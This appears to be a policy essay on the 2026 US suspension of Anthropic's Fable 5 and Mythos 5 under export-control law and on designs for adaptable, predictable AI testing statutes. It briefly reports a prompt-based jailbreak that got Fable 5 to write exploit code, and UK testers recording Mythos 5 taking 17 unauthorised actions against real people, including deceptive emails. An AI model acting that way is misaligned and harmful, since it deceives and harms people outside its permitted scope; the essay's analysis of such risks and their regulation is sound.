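Officials can act on a new danger within days, but developers may never learn the criteria they used. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, one of its two most powerful models, three days after release. No federal statute gave officials a specific power to recall an unsafe AI model. The department instead used export-control law, which covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country.

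### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to use prompts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) noted that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells rival models. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told federal officials about the research, according to Gizmodo.

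At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not US citizens or permanent residents. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports the threat in its title. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

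The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic probably knew before the letter came that officials were worried, but it may not have known what would satisfy them.

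On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and judged its safeguards appropriate. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### A law written for other goods

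The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports that have both civilian and military uses. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, which the department wrote itself, on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It lets officials privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department does not publish these "is-informed" letters and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese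 buyers.

Congress let the Commerce Department choose which technologies to control. The department then gave itself the power to impose a licence by letter, and used a letter to set one company's obligations. Neither the statute, the department's rules nor the letter contains a test for an AI model's safeguards. When the department restricted Nvidia's chips in 2022, it at least published figures that engineers could design around. It published no standard for how hard a model must be to trick before foreigners may use it. Even the FRONTIER Act's loose comparison of benefits and risks would give a developer more guidance.

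The Act also exempts the department's decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that provide for public comment and ordinary court review. Challengers can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded those powers, but the controls ended a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide. Four members of the House of Representatives, including Jay Obernolte, asked in a letter whether the department had followed a public notice process that they believed the Act required, and what criteria it would use to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

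The government might have lost a lawsuit over whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The government would likely reply that a rival laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export regulations do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer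 can partly reconstruct the code. The major questions doctrine might not have helped a challenger, because Justice Kavanaugh considers it unsuited to national security.

Export law was also a poor fit for the danger because it restricts access by nationality, and the Amazon technique worked for anyone. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, the letter would have left Fable available to every American who knew the technique. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

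Developers would have had little reason to expect this from the department's earlier conduct. In May 2025 it had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule controlling model weights, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

### A testing scheme with a classified threshold

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which scores make a model a "covered frontier model." Developers may ask officials whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

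The order also states that its section on the new scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But the order does not change agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department could still impose a licence under export law.

Officials presented the finished or nearly finished framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. According to Nolan's source, officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or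 "national-security risk". Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework, and their developers do not know whether they may submit them.

The executive order classifies both the test and the process that sets the threshold, and lets officials share results with developers "as appropriate". Officials could instead keep only the test questions secret and still describe what a covered model can do.

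### Are officials regularly holding back releases?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, asserted that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria. The group campaigns for enforceable federal rules, and the paper's summary gives no examples alongside the claim. The public record from that summer contains the following cases.

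| Model | What officials did | Delay | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Required a licence for foreign users, three days after release | 18 days | None |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | The same | 14 days until the first approved organisations could return | None |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Asked the company to start with a small group of customers | 13 days between the limited and general releases | None |
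| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Had access before release | None reported | None |

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 numbered around 20 and all had government approval. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials approved customers case by case and that the eligibility criteria were unclear.

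"Regularly preventing" is an overstatement. Officials interrupted or slowed two launches in one month, and both companies' models reached the public by 9 July. Google shared a model in advance without any reported delay, and Anthropic kept releasing notable models into November.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had a free choice. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step at the government's request and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". But it agreed while Anthropic's best model was still offline, so refusing must have looked risky. Bullock calls the June action a de facto licensing regime. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, uses nearly the same words about the August framework, although he generally wants much less regulation than Americans for Responsible Innovation does. Unpublished requests may also have delayed other models,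 but secrecy makes this hard to prove or refute.

### What changed in developers' plans

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In the company's tests, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code as Fable. If those tests were sound, Anthropic made its product worse to block something attackers could get elsewhere. That looks like overcompliance, though officials might call it a reasonable margin of safety.

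Developers also began to involve officials earlier. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside them, and provide computing power for their research. OpenAI and Google showed models to officials before release. This is a sensible response to unpublished criteria, because showing officials a model is useful whatever criteria they apply.

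Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google then started drafting criteria of their own. The proposal scores a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first point, if Anthropic's tests are right. The department had left the criteria incomplete, and the regulated companies were supplying the rest.

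Securities filings are weaker evidence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could bring lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's safety views. But a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every possible risk, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate. These passages show that Anthropic's lawyers took the risk seriously, but not that the company delayed a model or cancelled a project.

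Forecasts and opinions are even weaker evidence, because they don't show that anyone changed a budget. After the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the chance of Anthropic listing its shares by late May 2027 had fallen from about 88% to 78%, but its median estimate of the listing date hardly moved. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were concerned about the government's willingness to intervene.

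### Speed against preparation

Supporters of broad powers can point out that Congress had not foreseen a publicly available model that might help strangers break into computers, and that state laws on frontier AI did not let officials withdraw such a model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 against real people and organisations during tests, including deceptive emails, as Nolan reports. The institute had switched off key safeguards and given the model internet access, so the tests are weak evidence of how Fable behaves in ordinary use, but they suggest that officials had reason to fear what a full jailbreak would release.

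If Amazon had found a serious jailbreak, waiting months for a regulation would have been reckless. The flaw it did find seems to have been minor, though most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic. Officials who act within days will sometimes be wrong. The order also cut allied countries off from tools they were using for cyber defence.

This argument justifies acting before the criteria are ready, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping them unpublished in August, when officials had been working on the framework for two months and no longer faced the June emergency.

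The opposing argument is that a company cannot prepare for criteria it has never seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns $10 million a day and its developer sees a 10% chance of an 18-day suspension. A $12 million safeguard would cut that chance to 2% if it fixed the weakness that worries officials, for an expected saving of $14.4 million. If the developer thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that officials care about that weakness, the expected saving falls to $4.8 million, and the safeguard is not worth buying. Secret criteria can therefore discourage safety spending even when the threat of suspension is real.

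Large developers can reduce this uncertainty by asking officials. Anthropic says it dealt with at least four government offices in the ten weeks before the end of June, and OpenAI's chief executive visited the White House to discuss the tests, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework. A smaller laboratory that was not there would have to plan its next release from press reports.

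## Can a law be both adaptable and predictable?

Legislators have tried several ways to let a law change while keeping it predictable for companies. Each has a weakness, but combining them in one statute offsets some of these weaknesses.

### A minimum that can only rise

In its August 2026 blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that a federal regulator set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and revise them on a regular cycle. The statute would list five kinds of risk that every framework must address: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. The regulator could add to this list but not remove anything from it, and could not set a standard below a level already reached. Developers might have to spend more later, but a new administration could not make their earlier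 spending pointless by excusing their rivals from the requirements.

American energy law has a similar provision for household appliances. In 2001 the Energy Department raised the minimum efficiency rating of central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The next administration tried to lower it to 12, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the reduction, and the higher rating took effect in 2006. In 2020, however, the department put dishwashers with short cycles into a new class and set no efficiency standard for it, so the law's protection depended on how the department defined its classes.

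A minimum that can only rise also makes mistakes hard to undo. ARI would let technical requirements relax as the science improves, provided that the margin of safety does not shrink. Engineers can check an air conditioner's efficiency by measuring the electricity it uses, but nobody can measure a model's margin of safety that way. A regulator who wanted to drop a useless test might have to prove that dropping it would not reduce safety. Fixing the list of risks in the statute is safer than fixing the tests, because a test can become outdated within a year, while biological weapons will still be dangerous.

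### Deadlines with a strict default

Statutory deadlines alone do little to make agencies regulate on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports that agencies miss these deadlines much more often than they meet them, and that a deadline speeds up a regulation by only a few months on average. In 2010 Congress gave financial regulators nine months to restrict bankers' bonuses, but they had still not issued a final regulation by March 2026.

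Congress took a harsher approach in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, which required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide how companies must treat each hazardous waste before burying it. If the agency missed the deadline for a waste, nobody could bury that waste, even after treating it. Lawyers call this kind of default a "hammer". The EPA met every deadline for wastes already listed as hazardous when the law passed, with the last falling on 8 May 1990.

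In the same law, Congress set a six-month deadline for wastes that the EPA added to the list later, but no ban would take effect if the agency missed it. The agency missed those deadlines and agreed to a timetable only after an environmental group sued, according to the EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. Six months was very short, but the lack of a penalty probably explains much of the difference.

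Meeting the deadlines did not guarantee good regulations. In a separate case, a court ruled that the last regulation in the series had not dealt with other dangerous substances that some wastes might contain. The EPA issued four more rounds of rules between 1991 and 1998 in response to the two lawsuits.

Congress chose a milder default for food labels in 1990. If the agency did not finish its rules within 24 months, its draft would become binding. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that this default pushed officials to settle the main issues and strengthened their position against both the food industry and the rest of the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which such pressure led an agency to neglect other duties, leave decisions to junior staff and rush some scientific questions.

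Strict defaults may also affect who sues. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. For mortgages, the statute set strict duties to check that borrowers could repay, which would apply automatically if the new consumer finance bureau did not write regulations within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the bureau detailed evidence, the bureau eased its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. For debit cards, Congress required only that the fees banks charge shops be "reasonable and proportional" to cost. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, or 23 cents on a $40 sale. Shops sued and lost, then sued again elsewhere, and a court voided the regulation in 2025.

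Lipton argues that a default cap would have protected the debit-card regulation, because banks could not have charged whatever they liked if a court had voided it. But the lawsuits against the regulation came from shops that wanted lower fees, and a stricter default would have given them more reason to sue. Lipton recommends that campaigners challenge regulations that are weaker than the statutory default. A strict default in an AI law might therefore discourage lawsuits from developers but encourage them from safety groups.

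Legislators also have to write the default, which is hard when the subject changes quickly. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* describes the hazardous-waste law as so detailed that much of it reads like agency regulations. Legislators must then be willing to let the default take effect. The EU's lawmakers were unwilling to do so when standards for high-risk AI were not ready.

### Time to prepare

Starting a duty a fixed time after the regulations are final guarantees companies time to prepare, but gives those that dislike the duty an incentive to slow the drafting. A strict default removes much of that incentive.

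Dodd-Frank combined adaptability and predictability for mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011 and issued its main mortgage regulation in January 2013, eleven days before the statute's default requirements would have applied. The regulation took effect a year later, the longest delay the statute allowed, so lenders had plenty of time to prepare and could not lobby for more. A year would be too long for AI, because a developer can release several important models in that time. A delay of six months for the first regulations and less for revisions would be a reasonable compromise.

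### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects companies from penalties if they meet specific conditions, such as following an approved code. The law can keep a broad duty while giving cautious companies one known way to satisfy it.

In 2009 Congress required credit-card late fees to be "reasonable and proportional", and allowed regulators to set an amount that companies could safely charge. The Federal Reserve chose up to $25 for a first late payment and $35 for later ones, rising with inflation. Lipton reports that apparently every card company now sets its fees by these figures. That makes the rule very predictable, but it also suggests that the safe amount was more generous than the statute required. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to cut the safe amount to $8 for the larger card companies, but a Texas court blocked the change.

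An AI safe harbour could go the same way. If the approved code required six tests, developers would run six, and an agency that later wanted eight would face companies defending a practice they had followed for years. ARI rejects any safe harbour for developers, and under its approach passing an examination would not protect them from lawsuits. A narrower safe harbour would protect a company from fines over its choice of tests, but not from claims by people its model had harmed.

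### Verifiers who compete

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so Congress would not have to guess which approach was best.

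They might also compete to be lenient, because developers would be their customers. Ball includes safeguards against this. Some of the best evidence on such safeguards comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

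ARI's proposal resembles the Gujarat reforms. Government examiners would do all the verification at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Later, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one client. A large disagreement between two examiners would prompt a review.

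Gujarat's auditors measured smoke against a fixed limit, though, so a second visit could reveal a false report. Two AI verifiers who reach different conclusions about an open-ended goal may both be honest. ARI would address this by letting verifiers judge only whether a developer follows its framework, while the government decides whether the framework is good enough. This would also avoid much of the legal trouble over private delegates, but it would give up most of the competition between ideas that Ball wants.

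### Laws and orders that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. ARI would end its whole scheme after nine years, with official reviews beforehand. Legislators would have to reconsider a law written for the technology of 2026, and companies would know the end date in advance, but not what would follow.

From 2007, federal officials required American chemical plants that might attract terrorists to write and follow security plans. Congress renewed the programme several times, but it lapsed in July 2023 when Congress missed the renewal date. Inspections stopped, and the plants no longer had a federal duty to follow their plans. A developer deciding in year eight of an AI law with an expiry date whether to buy equipment that lasts ten years would have reason to rent it instead, much as power plants waited for the courts before buying scrubbers. A clause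 that required a review but kept the law in force would avoid this, though it would put less pressure on Congress.

Expiry suits emergency orders better, because it limits the damage from a hasty decision. Since 1978, American intelligence law has let the Attorney General approve an urgent wiretap and ask a court afterwards. If no judge approves it in time, the wiretap must stop. Congress has lengthened that deadline from 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

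Under ARI's blueprint, an order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Officials who restricted Anthropic's models on Friday 12 June 2026 would have had to file their evidence by Monday evening. Once the government asked, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a maximum period that ARI does not specify. ARI also wants development or release to stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, which could halt a model for weeks without an emergency order.

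The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would give courts a smaller role. Except for constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Commerce Secretary had issued a final one, which could take 45 days. Anthropic's 18-day suspension would have ended before then. But the order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which is what Anthropic most needed to know in June.

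### Regulations without public comment

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for a system that licenses AI models. They want Congress to exempt such a system from public comment, White House review and the law on government paperwork.

Their own figures suggest that public comment is the shortest of the three delays. White House review can take up to 90 days before an agency proposes a regulation and another 90 before it issues the final version. Approval for new reporting forms can take up to 208 days. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days. If each step took the longest of these times and none overlapped, the total would be 448 days, with comment taking 60 of them, or about 13%. Officials also have to read and answer the comments, which can take months, but an exemption from White House review and form approval would probably save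 more time than an exemption from comment.

Companies would lose more if public comment ended. They often first learn what they will have to do from a proposed rule, and commenting lets them point out mistakes. The mortgage lenders' evidence on small loans changed the final regulation. Without public comment, an AI developer might not see a faulty test until the day it became compulsory.

Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", though courts interpret the exception narrowly. In 2004 a federal appeals court let aviation officials use it for a regulation on pilots who posed a security risk. A judge later struck down the COVID-19 mask requirement on public transport, partly because health officials had misused the exception. Mark and Scher are right that an exemption written by Congress would be safer in court.

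Congress could save much of the time without a blanket exemption. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986) summarises a ruling that White House review had to end in time for the EPA to meet a statutory deadline, so a firm date can shorten the review. In a real emergency, an agency can issue an interim regulation that applies at once and take comments afterwards. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* finds that agencies working to deadlines are more likely to do this. Congress could make such regulations expire after a few months unless the agency had completed the normal procedure, so that officials could not use a single emergency to avoid comment permanently.

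### One testing duty, rewritten

A bare testing duty might read: "A developer shall take reasonable care to test a model before release." The version below combines the more promising devices, using invented dates and figures.

1. From month 3, a company that spent more than $100 million on training AI in the past year shall test each general-purpose model before release. It shall test whether the model can help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape its developer's control, and shall publish its methods.
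2. The agency shall propose detailed tests by month 6, accept comments for 45 days and issue final regulations by month 12. It may add risks, and may exempt models weaker than those already widely available. It may not remove a risk.
3. Regulations bind developers six months after the agency issues them.
4. If no regulations bind developers at month 18 or at any later time, developers shall give federal evaluators access to each new model for 30 days before release.
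5. A developer that follows the regulations cannot be fined for its choice of tests, unless it knew of a danger that they missed. This is no defence to a lawsuit over harm.
6. If a new danger appears, the agency may require an extra test at 14 days' notice. The requirement lapses after 180 days unless the agency has put it through public comment.

The first clause has no compute threshold because developers can now build leading models below the one the states use. It follows Ball's argument for regulating companies rather than models, and borrows the spending figure from ARI. The fourth clause is the strict default. A developer can comply with it even if the evaluators do nothing, and because evaluators choose their own tests, they don't have to use questions that Congress wrote years earlier. It also applies if a court voids the regulations, so companies would still have a duty after a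 successful lawsuit.

### Two years under each version

Suppose a developer earns $800 million a year and releases a new model every four months. It is considering a $20 million laboratory that would be useful for only one kind of biological test.

Under the rewritten duty, the company's compliance officer knows the three risks and all the main dates from the first day. The company hires biologists and security testers at once, because any regulation will require their skills, but postpones building the laboratory. It tests the month-4 model with its own methods. In month 6 the agency proposes regulations that include the biological test but require developers to repeat it after every small update. The company objects that this would delay security fixes. The final text in month 12 requires repeating the test only after major changes, and the company has six months to build the laboratory.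 When it releases its month-20 model, it knows that following the regulations will protect it from a fine.

If the agency produces nothing by month 12, the company knows that each release from month 18 may have to wait 30 days for federal evaluators. With three releases a year, it could lose up to 90 days of sales of its newest models. The company could reduce that loss by finishing models earlier, but it would also have good reason to press the agency to finish its work.

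Under the bare duty, the company must take reasonable care from the first day. Its lawyers study cases about other products, and its engineers copy what rivals have published. Advice for six releases costs $1.2 million, at the invented figure of $200,000 per release used earlier. Nobody can say whether a careful company would build the laboratory, so the company here probably rents space in someone else's. By month 24, no court has ruled on its testing because nobody has sued, and the officer knows little more about what the duty requires than on the first day.

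The bare duty works better if a new danger emerges in month 21. A careful developer would start testing for it that week, because reasonable care arguably requires it. Under the rewritten duty, many companies would wait for the agency to act, although clause 5's exception for known dangers gives them some reason not to wait. But under the bare duty, a careless company could ignore the danger and later argue that no rival had tested for it either.

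The rewritten duty also needs an agency with enough experts to draft good tests for three very different risks in six months. If the tests were poor, developers could comply with them, avoid fines, and still release dangerous models.
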